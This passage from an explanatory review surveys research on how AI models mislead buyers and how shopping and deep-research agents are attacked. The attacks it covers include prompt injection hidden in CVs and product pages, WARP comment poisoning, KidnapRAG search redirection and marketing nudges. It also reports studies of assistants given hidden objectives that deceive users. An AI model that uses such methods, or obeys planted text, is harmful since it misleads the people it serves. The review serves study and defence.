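Adding psychological tactics didn't increase the harmful shifts, so an operator may need only a model and an objective, not expertise in persuasion. The tactics did move people's ratings further in the financial situations, and they may also have made the manipulation easier to notice. Without being asked, 28.9% of people in the financial group who faced the tactics mentioned signs of ulterior motives, compared with 13.2% of those who faced the hidden objective alone and none of those with the neutral agent. Each of these groups had only about 39 people, so the percentages represent roughly eleven people and five. Between 76% and 87% of people who talked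 to a manipulative agent still called it helpful.

The scenarios were hypothetical, so participants may have deferred to the assistant more readily than they would with their own money. Because some of the harmful products didn't exist, the experiment mixed false claims with reframing and can't show how much each contributed.

### A slant that nobody ordered

AI summaries of product reviews can influence buyers even if nobody has told the model to take a side. In an experiment reported by UC San Diego, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. The university described this gap of 32 percentage points as "32% more likely", but the relative increase is about 62%.

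The researchers chose the summaries that changed the tone of the review the most, for example from negative to positive, so the result shows how people respond to strongly reframed reviews rather than to ordinary summaries. Participants also spent no money.

Ordinary summaries don't seem to lean so consistently towards a sale. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the same research, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four small or older models each summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews. For three of the models, 6.5% to 7.9% of summaries were more favourable than the review, and 7.3% to 8.1% were less favourable. For the fourth, Phi-3-mini, 10.7% were more favourable and 23.8% were less favourable. The most common change was from a positive review to a neutral summary.

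For three of these models, changes in both directions would largely cancel out over many products, but not for a person who buys one headset based on one summary. An operator's instruction, by contrast, can push every summary in the same direction.

Summaries can also slant a review by drawing too heavily on one part of it. The published paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), found that summaries favored the earlier parts of the text in 10.12% of cases. If a review opens with praise and ends with the fault that made the customer return the product, a summary with this bias would make the product look better than the full review does.

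### Explanations that support a false answer

An assistant usually gives reasons for its recommendations. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested whether reasons make a false answer more believable. In a preregistered experiment, 1,192 people rated how true they thought 20 news headlines or trivia statements were. After each rating, an AI system labeled the statement true or false, and they could revise their rating. About half saw only this label, and the rest also saw an explanation, which was deceptive about half the time.

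Deceptive explanations increased people's belief in false news headlines and reduced their belief in true ones more than a false verdict alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking weren't necessarily better protected. The explanation's logic mattered more, and people were less persuaded when its claims wouldn't support the verdict even if they were true. For example, a buyer might reject the argument that generator B is more reliable because it uses less fuel, but accept one based on a forged endurance test.

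The experiment measured beliefs, not choices, and the explanations came from GPT-3, which is now very old. The researchers generated many explanations and kept only those that passed their checks, so the deceptive ones were better than typical GPT-3 output. In one of its printed trivia examples, the paper labels as true the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black, and as deceptive the explanation that it is bright orange. Flight recorders are orange, so if the experiment contained the same mistake, people who believed that explanation were right. The headline results are therefore safer evidence than the trivia results.

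*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan et al., 2026) studied 120 people and found that responses framed as coming from an authority had the strongest effect. It is hard to tell how strong, because the main result is an index that combines compliance, trust and emotional reaction. Authority framing scored 0.58 on this index and neutral responses scored 0.22. The paper doesn't report the share of people who followed the advice or describe the tasks in enough detail to show what following it involved. It also reports the correlation between the strength of manipulation and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. The study adds little to the evidence until these problems are resolved.

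### When a person's own agent has been compromised

People have less reason to suspect an agent working for them than the shoppers in the bookshop had to suspect a seller. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to complete with an AI agent, such as picking the best job candidate or choosing how to travel. Each person did three of nine possible tasks, and an attack had compromised the agent in every one.

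Five of the nine attacks were prompt injections, such as a command hidden in a CV that changed how the agent ranked candidates. In another, the agent inflated a price to make a preferred travel company look better. Only one used a poisoned retrieval corpus, which led the agent to recommend a malicious software package to programmers. So the study mainly tests whether people notice that their agent is misleading them, whatever the cause.

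After the tasks, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The rate depended on which of three warnings people had seen:

| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start of the session | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious | 25.0% |

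Few people understood what had happened. Only 2.7% of those shown the notice at the start could describe the attack correctly. People who were more confident in their ability to spot problems noticed something about as often (8.0%) as those who were less confident (8.9%).

Interrupting people worked best when they could check the output easily. The alert raised the rate from 6.3% to 40% in the cover letter writing task and from 9.8% to 50% in the web search task. In the travel task, the rate rose only from 7.9% to 15%, because comparing itineraries and prices takes more work. A buyer who gets an alert about a generator comparison would probably respond more like people in the travel task, since she would have to find and read the test reports herself.

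The alert may be less useful in practice than these figures make it look. It appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so something had to recognise that output as suspicious first. Even with an alert on the screen, three quarters of the responses recorded nothing unusual. Every task contained an attack, so the study couldn't measure how often people wrongly judge unmanipulated cases to be manipulated (the false-positive rate). The warnings may therefore have made people better at spotting attacks or just more suspicious of everything.

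Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing security warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected.

The exact rates are uncertain. The paper's text describes three groups of about 100 people, but its tables give groups of 183, 60 and 60. Another table lists 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, which is higher than the rate for any of the three groups. That would be impossible if all the figures counted people. The group rates probably count tasks, so someone who noticed one attack out of three would add only a third as much as someone who noticed all three. If so, the paper's headline claim that only 8.6% of participants noticed understates how many did, though most people still noticed no attacks.

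Li and colleagues also argue that experts are easier to deceive. With the notice at the start, 6.8% of people with advanced technical expertise noticed something, compared with 9.6% of others. The difference is small, and the table gives no significance test. In the task with the poisoned corpus, none of the experts noticed the malicious package, while 8.1% of the others did. These results are weak evidence that expertise makes people more vulnerable, but they give no reason to think it protected them.

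### Following bad advice when nobody is steering

People also over-rely on AI, following its advice even when it is wrong. This differs from manipulation because nobody chose the direction of the error. Researchers can easily confuse the two if they only compare a steered assistant with no assistant. Suppose people make the right choice 70% of the time on their own, 60% with an ordinary assistant and 45% with a steered one (these numbers are invented). Accuracy is 25 percentage points lower with the steered assistant than with no assistant, but steering caused only 15 points of that loss. The other 10 came from over-reliance, since the ordinary assistant lowers accuracy by the same amount.

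*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured over-reliance on AI in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, for help. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong, so following its advice couldn't be a sensible way to save effort.

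In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the model. In a repeat with prewritten wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. When another experiment displayed the advice automatically, the share who declined fell from 35% to 1%. That setup is closer to a search engine that puts an AI summary above its results.

The advice made people less accurate and more confident. In the second study, people without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, and their average confidence was 29.6. Those with AI answered 10% correctly, but their average confidence was 75.9. High confidence is therefore no evidence that someone has avoided being misled, and this applies to the steered bookshop shoppers, who felt as sure of their choice as anyone else.

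Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, those with AI asked for advice less often, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. Declining to answer cost nothing, but they still did so only 2% of the time. If these percentages cover all six questions, the average person with AI lost about 38 cents, compared with 8 cents for a person without it.

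Marcoccia and colleagues don't claim that assistants are usually this unreliable. The newer models they tried, including GPT-5.5, all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Their experiments show what people do when the available answer happens to be wrong. A manipulator can exploit the same behavior by making all the errors favor one product, whereas an unreliable assistant that no one has manipulated gives different people different wrong answers, and no one in particular profits.

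Advice doesn't always change behaviour, though. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found language models more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisors. Yet their decisions about donating money did not differ by whether they had received advice from a model, a person or no one. Ratings of how convincing an assistant was are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

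The type of decision may explain the difference. People probably have some idea of how much they want to give to charity, but few remember the colour of a uniform in a film, so most can't check a wrong answer against their own memory. Someone buying a generator is in between. She knows she cares most about reliability, which gives her some protection when the assistant dwells on fuel costs, but she depends on the assistant to tell her how often each machine broke down in testing.

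## What changes when an AI agent reads the evidence and decides?

The generator buyer could delegate the whole purchase to an AI agent. She tells it what matters to her, and it finds the evidence, chooses a generator and orders it. A manipulator then has to mislead the agent instead of her, and how much she can check afterwards depends on where the agent got its evidence.

### Two ways to delegate

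The agent can search the corpus itself, reading manuals, test reports and reviews. It can instead ask another assistant, such as the one on a dealer's website, and decide from the answer, but someone may already have manipulated that assistant.

| | The agent searches for itself | The agent consults an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | The retrieved documents | An answer that another model wrote from them |
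| Who can interfere | Anyone who can plant documents or control the ranking | The same people, and the assistant's operator |
| What the buyer no longer sees | The searches, the pages and the options the agent rejected | All of that, and the assistant's answer |
| What a log of the agent's work could show her | Every page it read | The answer and its citations, but not what the assistant left out |

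If the dealer's assistant omits the endurance test, the agent never learns that the test exists, and its log can't show the omission. Some of the bookshop customers suspected their assistant of bias, but the buyer never sees the conversation, so she can't notice clues in the wording. An agent could protect her by consulting several assistants and doing its own search.

### The chance of meeting a poisoned page

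An agent that searches for itself can read far more than a person would, so it has more chances to meet a poisoned page. If poisoned pages make up a share p of what it might read, and each page is an independent draw, the chance of meeting at least one in n pages is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, for an agent that reads 50 pages and about 6% for a person who reads three.

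An agent that reads 50 pages is more likely to encounter a poisoned one than a person who reads three, but it isn't necessarily more likely to be misled, because it also has more evidence that could correct the error. If one page is false, the agent has 49 others to compare it with, while the person has only two.

The calculation also assumes that the draws are independent, which is doubtful because related searches often return the same pages. If 50 readings cover only ten different pages, the chance of reading a poisoned one falls to 18%. But an agent that does read one will read it about five times, and Schuster and colleagues found that repetition alone makes models favour a claim. Attackers also don't choose pages at random, and they would do better to poison the ones that agents retrieve repeatedly.

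### One edited page, many reports

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested that strategy at Cornell Tech in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. A deep-research agent breaks a question into many web searches and writes a long report with sources. The researchers put 176 questions through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, including antivirus software, restaurants and how to cancel a cable contract.

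Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites with user-written content, mostly Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 groups, each system retrieved the same user-written page for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 different questions.

Anyone can add a comment to a page like that. The attack, which the paper calls WARP, adds a short recommendation for something that doesn't exist, such as an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin. Rather than post the text online, the researchers used software to add it to the search results before the agent received them, and only when the search had returned the chosen page.

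The main test added about 13 words to one page's search snippet, which is normally about 25 words long. Another test added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, with three target pages for each group of questions. The planted text there made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agent retrieved.

| Test | System | Runs that retrieved an edited page | Fake entity in the report, when retrieved | Fake entity in the report, all runs |
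|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 words, one page's snippet | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| 130 words, three full threads | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| | STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| | OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

In the paper's best-known result, the fake entity appeared in 38% to 51% of reports, but this counts only runs in which the agent retrieved the edited page. Across all runs, the range was 22% to 37%. The abstract also says the full-thread results came from poisoning an entire subreddit, but the test described in the paper had three target pages.

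Surrounding the planted text with much more genuine text made surprisingly little difference. Once Co-STORM had retrieved an edited page, the fake entity was about as likely to appear in the report when it came from a full thread as when it came from a snippet. Zhang and colleagues explain that none of the systems filters the content within a page, so they take in an added comment along with the rest of the page.

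The results also show how much an attacker gains by choosing which page to poison. STORM retrieved about 28 pages per question. If attackers had poisoned 2% of pages at random, it would have had a 44% chance of retrieving at least one of them, by the formula above. A single well-chosen page reached it in 76% of runs. To match that rate, attackers poisoning pages at random would have to poison about 5% of all pages.

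**The success rate depended heavily on the topic.** When the systems retrieved the edited page, a fake roadside-assistance service got into 45% to 100% of reports, but a fake cryptocurrency got into at most 30%. In the product-comparison group, which is closest to the buyer's question, the rates were 14% for Co-STORM and 18% for STORM. These figures are rough because each group had only about 16 questions. Still, it makes sense that an invented product would rarely get into an answer about two named ones. The researchers didn't test whether a comment praising one of the named products would succeed more often.

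A larger test used 460 questions about dietary supplements and similar substances, many of them unapproved. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 21.5% of the questions and mentioned the nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. The rate was lower partly because the questions varied more, so fewer of them led to the same page.

The set-up made the attack easier in two ways. The researchers chose target pages by watching what each system retrieved for the test questions, and the model that wrote the planted text had seen 80% of the questions in each group. But they also made the attack harder by always putting the text at the end of the page, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

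All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers couldn't attack OpenAI's or Google's deep-research products without publishing false content, so they only counted the sources those products cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. Google's product may therefore be more exposed, but citations don't show everything an agent has read.

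Being mentioned is also a weaker outcome than being chosen. In the restaurant example, the invented restaurant appeared after several real ones. A reader could have picked any of them, and so might an agent that had to book one table.

### When a document redirects the search

An agent that searches repeatedly can recover from a bad page by searching again. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that this makes ordinary poisoning less effective, and then tested an attack on the search process. A planted document gives the agent a reason to look for something else, and the new search leads to more documents from the same attacker. Each step takes the agent further from the original question. A single document can start the diversion, but the full attack requires a chain of them.

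KidnapRAG made agents give the attacker's response in 23% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and question set, compared with 0% to 10% for PoisonedRAG against the same agents. The comparison somewhat favors KidnapRAG because the main tests used the same harmful response as the target for every question, whereas PoisonedRAG's texts are normally written to support a plausible wrong answer.

The agents' resistance to PoisonedRAG was also less complete than those figures suggest, because the attack can keep an agent from answering correctly without making it give the attacker's response. One agent, built on Qwen2.5-32B, answered 68% of HotpotQA questions correctly without an attack and 44% with PoisonedRAG, even though it gave the attacker's response only 8% of the time.

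The attacker in these tests could see the agent's search queries, which some commercial products display. The tests used four open models from 2024 and early 2025.

### Writing for the machine that chooses

Sellers can influence an agent through the wording of their own pages, without using false documents. Nestaas and colleagues showed this in 2024 by having Bing Copilot compare a fictitious camera with real ones from brands such as Nikon. Adding a hidden command to the fictitious camera's page raised the rate at which Copilot recommended it from 34.0% to 59.4%, while the rate for the real cameras stayed at 57.9%.

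This was mostly prompt injection, so it tested obedience to instructions more than judgement of evidence. The researchers also had to tell Copilot to look at their website, because its pages ranked too low for Copilot to find unprompted. They reported the attack to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft added protections.

Each seller gained by attacking, whatever its rivals did, but when several attacked at once, they all got fewer recommendations than if nobody had. This prisoner's dilemma suggests that sellers may adopt such methods even if they would all prefer a market without them.

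In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary marketing language instead of commands. They gave models a list of ten products, changed one description and asked for recommendations. Stressing how many people had bought the product raised its recommendation rate by about 10 to 22 percentage points. Stressing exclusivity lowered the rate by 16 to 46 points, and stressing scarcity lowered it by 14 to 23. These averages exclude products whose change wasn't statistically significant, so the typical effect was smaller.

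Marketers use scarcity and exclusivity because they work on people, but the paper's abstract and results table show that such wording makes a page less appealing to AI agents. A seller therefore can't assume that a page written for human shoppers will also appeal to their agents. One passage in the paper contradicts these results by listing both among the wordings that help.

### Nudges in a game with known payoffs

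A nudge changes how options are presented without changing the options themselves. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) tested nudges in a game where every choice has a known value.

The player sees a grid in which each column is a basket and each row is a type of prize worth a stated number of points. The cells show how many of each prize a basket contains, but they start out hidden, and the player spends points to reveal them one at a time. A basket's value is a weighted sum, like the buyer's totals for her generators. If prize A is worth 19 points and prize B 11, a basket with eight As and four Bs is worth 19 × 8 + 11 × 4 = 196 points. A player who chose that basket after revealing three cells at 2 points each would keep 190. Picking at random earns 150 points on average, and the best possible strategy earns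 about 184.

The researchers tested 14 models and compared them with people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment. They used four kinds of nudge:

- **Default.** The game offers one basket at the start, and the player can accept or decline it. The default is the basket with the most prizes in total, so it is often a good choice.
- **Suggestion.** The game recommends a random basket, either before or after the player has made a first choice.
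- **Highlighting.** One random row costs 1 point per cell to reveal, while the others cost 3.
- **Optimal nudge.** The game reveals six cells for free, three of them chosen by a model of human decision-making to help the player as much as possible.

Making a basket the default raised how often people chose it from 51% to 88%. When a basket was the default, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini chose it every time.

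Suggestions are a better test of judgement because the suggested basket is random. People took early suggestions 35% of the time and late ones 25%. Eight of the models took early suggestions significantly more often than people did. Many models took late suggestions 42% to 77% of the time, but o3 Mini took only 7%. The timing is unrelated to the basket's value, so reacting to it that strongly is also a weakness.

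When the cheap row wasn't the most valuable one, people still started with it 57% of the time, and several models did so 83% to 100% of the time. These models seem to have treated a low price as a sign that the information was important.

**The strongest reasoning models did better.** GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people on defaults, suggestions or highlighting. An earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), covered only eight older models, all of which took early suggestions more often than people did. The newer results therefore suggest that models have improved.

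That progress depends on how much reasoning someone pays for. On its minimal reasoning setting, GPT-5 chose the default 99% of the time. On the low setting it chose the default less often, but it cost nearly 30 times as much as on minimal, and the medium setting cost about 100 times as much. A company that runs thousands of purchases a day therefore has a financial reason to choose the minimal setting.

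Final scores can hide the problem. With a default on offer, nearly all the models earned 175 to 179 points, about the same as people, because the default was usually good. With random suggestions, most models earned 137 to 166 points, while people earned at least 171. Nobody set the game's defaults to exploit the player, but a shop could easily do that.

### Shopping with equal prices and ratings

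*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a task closer to real shopping than the grid of hidden numbers. The researchers built ABxLab, software that changes web pages before an agent sees them. Agents running on 17 models opened two product pages in a copy of an online store and put one product in the cart. Over more than 80,000 trials, the researchers varied the order of the pages and added lines such as a claim that the product was a best seller.

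The test used ordinary pairs of products, then pairs with equal ratings, and finally pairs with equal ratings and equal prices. The table shows how many percentage points an added line raised the chance that an agent would choose the product.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 55.8 |
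| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 9.9 | Not tested |

With ratings and prices equal, 14 of the 17 models responded significantly. Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as strongly biased, but good judgement would explain part of the larger effects. If two products look the same in every other way, a recommendation from a respected reviewer is a sensible reason to choose one. The line with the biggest effect claimed such a recommendation, and the line with the second biggest offered two for the price of one, which is a real saving.

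The ordinary pairs are therefore a better guide to how much a nudge can override. On those pairs, GPT-5 and o3 responded to the nudge about as much as people did, while Claude Sonnet 4 responded almost four times as much. The human figure is imprecise because it comes from only 30 people, who made 50 choices each.

Page order is a cleaner test because it carries no information about quality. When ratings and prices were equal, order affected the choices of 13 of the 17 models. Most of these more often chose the product they saw second, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 47 points. GPT-4.1 Nano favored the first by 93 points. GPT-5 and o3 showed no significant effect.

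Six of the models also received a short description of the user. When the user was described as distrusting experts, expert recommendations had almost no effect. When the user was described as valuing experts, the models followed the recommendations almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings instead of weighing them against the user's preference.

That could help or hurt the generator buyer. An agent that reduced her wishes to "buy the most reliable" would choose A, and would switch to B only if a forged report pushed A's reliability score below B's 6. With her real weights, it would switch at any score below 7.6. But if she also complained about fuel bills, the agent might consider only running cost and buy B even if no one had tampered with the evidence.

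### How old the models are

| Study | Newest models tested | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Nestaas and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus | 2024 |
| Zhang and colleagues (WARP) | GPT-4o-mini | 2024 |
| Filandrianos and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 |
| Choi and colleagues (KidnapRAG) | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-32B | Early 2025 |
| Cherep and colleagues (ABxLab) | GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Cherep and colleagues (prize grid) | GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | August and September 2025 |

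None of these studies included a model from 2026. This matters most for WARP, whose results all come from one small model. In the prize-grid study, small older models were among the easiest to nudge, so a stronger model might resist planted comments better. But planted facts are a different problem from nudges, because a false comment about a restaurant looks just like a true one, whereas a model can learn that a default proves nothing.

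### Is the agent safer than the buyer?

An agent can read as far as the endurance test at the bottom of the results, while the buyer might have got bored and stopped after the first page. In the prize grid, GPT-5 earned 167 points without any nudge, compared with 161 for people, so the best models can already search more efficiently than a person. Older models were erratic. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely revealed anything before choosing, and GPT-4o Mini spent far too many points uncovering information.

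Reading more sources also helps if they are independent. WARP works because sources often aren't independent, so even an agent that runs dozens of searches may keep finding the same few threads. If the agent relies on the dealer's assistant, asking it 50 questions is no better than asking one, because the same system prompt shapes every answer.

Consistency is the most appealing argument for using agents, but it doesn't protect every part of a decision. An agent could apply the buyer's weights exactly, however much text it read about fuel prices. The user-profile results suggest that models given only a one-sentence description didn't do this, though someone could write the weights into ordinary software and use the model only to read the evidence. That would protect the weights but not the scores, so a forged test report could still determine the choice.

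Consistency also helps an attacker. A sales pitch that works on one person may fail on another, but copies of the same model tend to fail together. A seller can privately test wordings on the model that shoppers' agents use, keep the one that works, and expect it to work on most of those agents. Different systems also share sources. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 recurring user-written pages in common, so one edited page could reach users of both.

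Unlike *The Illusion of Choice*, by Choi, Ali and colleagues, none of these studies gave people and agents the same false documents, so they can't show which would choose worse. They suggest that the answer depends heavily on the model and how much reasoning it is allowed. A cheap agent that accepts every default probably shops worse than the buyer, while a strong one with time to think may be no easier to nudge than she is.

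Delegation also removes the person who might have caught a mistake before the money was spent. That check was never very strong, since most people in Li and colleagues' study noticed nothing wrong when their own agent was compromised. But a person knows things that aren't in the corpus. If the buyer's neighbour has run generator A for ten years without trouble, a forged report of constant breakdowns would make her suspicious, but her agent doesn't know about the neighbour's experience.

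## How do people and agents compare when the same kind of system misleads them?

Researchers have to mislead both the generator buyer and her agent with the same kind of system to find out which would choose worse. Choi, Ali, Czarnecki and Shi misled both people and agents this way in *The Illusion of Choice*, which they presented in Seoul in 2026 at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. Soder and Wei proposed the workshop in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* as a venue for technical work that supports AI governance, such as evaluations, safeguards and access controls.

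Human participants and delegated agents made decisions in an invented task for which the researchers knew the best option. The researchers compared a neutral RAG system with one that combined poisoned sources and reframing instructions.

| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in decision accuracy under manipulation | Up to 50 points | Up to 28 points |
| Recognised the manipulation after disclosure | 60% | Not given |
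| Corrected their initial decision after new evidence | 40% | 93% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 48% |

The agents lost less accuracy and corrected themselves more often, but they also raised more false alarms. The differences between people and agents are large, but the abstract gives no sample sizes, models, task details or margins of error, so we can't tell how precise they are. The researchers describe the work as an initial study.

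### Smaller losses, but not necessarily better decisions

The abstract reports how far accuracy fell, but not how accurate people or agents were with either system. People's accuracy fell by 50 points, so they were right at least half the time with the neutral system and at most half the time with the manipulated one. Agents' accuracy fell by 28 points, which shows only that they were right at most 72% of the time with the manipulated system.

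Agents could therefore have lost fewer points and still chosen worse. If people fell from 90% to 40% and agents from 60% to 32%, the agents would look sturdier but would be wrong more often in both conditions. If both groups started at 80%, people would end at 30% and agents at 52%, and the buyer would do better to delegate. (These levels are invented.)

The words "up to" normally mean the largest of several results, and the abstract doesn't specify what varied between them. The largest result tends to overstate the typical effect, because it is often the largest partly by chance. If manipulation caused a true fall of 30 points in each of five versions of a task, and each measurement had a standard error of 10 points, the largest measured fall would average about 42 points.

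This exaggeration is worse for the group with noisier measurements. Researchers can cheaply run an agent thousands of times, but people are expensive to recruit. If the standard error for agents were only 3 points, their largest fall would average about 33. People would then seem to have lost about 8 points more than agents even if the true harm were the same. This could explain some of the reported 22-point gap, but probably not all of it.

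**In other experiments, agents were easier to influence than people.** MIT Media Lab describes the agents in its online-shopping experiment as far more susceptible than people, and many of the models in the prize-grid game were easier to nudge than people were. *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (2024) compared how people and models rated the credibility of web pages about COVID-19 treatments. Some raters also saw a decoy, a worse page that can make another piece of misinformation look better. The decoy affected both groups' ratings, but it affected the models' more widely.

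The type of manipulation may explain the difference. A best-seller label or a decoy changes how an option looks without adding much evidence about it, and many models react strongly to these cues. *The Illusion of Choice* used false evidence and slanted interpretation, which might work better on people than on agents. The result may also depend on whether the agents searched the documents themselves or read an assistant's answer, which the abstract doesn't specify. The 50 and 28 points are therefore weak evidence that agents in general are harder to mislead.

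### What is an alarm worth?

People in the manipulated condition recognised the manipulation 60% of the time after disclosure. Few shoppers in the bookshop experiment suspected anything, but they had usually received no warning.

"Disclosure" can mean several things. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants first judge an AI agent's advice and guess its goal. They then learn about its hidden incentive and judge the advice again before getting a full explanation. If the 60% recognition rate in *The Illusion of Choice* came after a general warning that some assistants were manipulated, people still had to work out whether theirs was one of them. If the researchers had told them exactly what the assistant was doing, it would be much more surprising that 40% still didn't recognise it.

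A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate, because the value of an alarm depends on how much more often people raise it for manipulated systems than for honest ones:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (hit rate / false-positive rate)

The hit rate is the share of manipulated systems that set off an alarm. With a hit rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 30%, an alarm doubles the odds that the system is manipulated. If one system in ten is manipulated, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18%.

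The next table applies the same rates to 1,000 assistants, 100 of which are manipulated. The last column assumes a hit rate of 100% for agents because the abstract doesn't report one.

| | People | Agents, if they caught every case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 60 | 100 |
| False alarms | 270 | 432 |
| Missed manipulations | 40 | 0 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 18% | 19% |

Even if agents caught every manipulated system, they would therefore raise more than four false alarms for every correct one. If they caught less than 96% of those systems, an agent's alarm would be weaker evidence of manipulation than a person's.

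A person's lack of suspicion is also only mildly reassuring. Of the 670 assistants that people don't suspect, 40 are manipulated, so the chance of manipulation falls from 10% to 6%.

This calculation assumes that the 60% and the 30% come from comparable questions. The researchers measured the 60% after disclosure, which may have made people more suspicious of everything. If they measured the 30% false-positive rate before disclosure, the rate afterwards might be higher. At 45%, for example, only about 13% of alarms would be correct.

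The result also depends on how common manipulation is. If half of all systems were manipulated, as they might be in an experiment, two thirds of the alarms people raised would be correct. If one in a hundred were manipulated, only about 2% would be. A detection rate that looks good in an experiment can therefore be of little use to a shopper who uses assistants that are rarely manipulated.

The generator buyer could still use her suspicion to decide when to open the test reports herself. She would need to check ten assistants on average to find a manipulated one if she chose them at random, but only five or six if she checked just those that made her suspicious. That reduction is useful if a check takes a few minutes, but her suspicion would be wrong four times out of five, so it is a poor reason to abandon an assistant.

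**A high false-positive rate can have two causes.** An agent may be bad at telling manipulated systems from honest ones, or it may be good at it but quick to raise an alarm. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements of this kind, separates the two with a measure of discrimination:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. For people, d′ is 0.253 − (−0.524), or about 0.78. A d′ of zero would mean they could not tell manipulated systems from unmanipulated ones. Agents with a false-positive rate of 48% would match people's score if they caught about 77% of manipulated systems.

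The researchers conclude that agents detect manipulation less reliably than people, but the abstract's only detection figure for agents is the false-positive rate. If the agents caught 90% of manipulated systems, they would be more suspicious than people but better at telling manipulated systems from unmanipulated ones, whereas if they caught 60%, they would be worse at it. Excess suspicion might be easier to fix, by requiring stronger grounds before an agent raises an alarm.

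### Is it good to change one's mind?

After seeing new evidence, 93% of agents and 40% of people corrected their initial decisions. If the generator buyer and her agent had both picked B because of a forged report, the agent would probably switch to A after reading the genuine endurance test, but the buyer might well stay with B.

But the same readiness could hurt her if the next document were the forged one. This is an inference, because the abstract reports only how often people and agents corrected a decision, not how often they abandoned a good one.

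A simple model shows when readiness to revise pays. Let a be the share of initial decisions that are right and s the share of new evidence that is sound. Sound evidence points to the best option and unsound evidence points away from it. Let r be the chance that someone follows new evidence that contradicts their decision, and assume it is the same for both kinds. Sound evidence then corrects a share r of the wrong decisions, and unsound evidence spoils a share r of the right ones:

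change in accuracy = s × r × (1 − a) − (1 − s) × r × a = r × (s − a)

Revising therefore helps only if the new evidence is sound more often than the initial decisions are right. Greater readiness to revise only makes the gain or loss larger. The table uses the two correction rates as values of r and assumes that 70% of initial decisions are right.

| Share of new evidence that is sound | People (r = 40%) | Agents (r = 93%) |
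|---|---|---|
| 90% | +8 points | +19 points |
| 70% | No change | No change |
| 50% | −8 points | −19 points |

An attacker who can plant one document can often plant a second, so an agent's new evidence may come from the same attacker as the evidence that misled it.

An agent would avoid this problem if it followed sound evidence more readily than unsound evidence. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) sets out to measure this by putting agents under several types of pressure from users and using signal detection to see whether they concede more readily to valid corrections than to manipulation. It also tests an instruction to change an answer only when a second look or checkable grounds support the change. The instruction works if it makes agents better at telling valid corrections from manipulation, not just less likely to concede.

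Other research suggests that models don't judge evidence very well. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that when nothing contradicted the evidence, models gave more weight to paraphrases of one piece of evidence than to independent pieces. Schuster and colleagues measured a similar weakness for repeated text. According to a summary of work by Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025), even reasoning models accepted incorrect feedback when it came with evidence.

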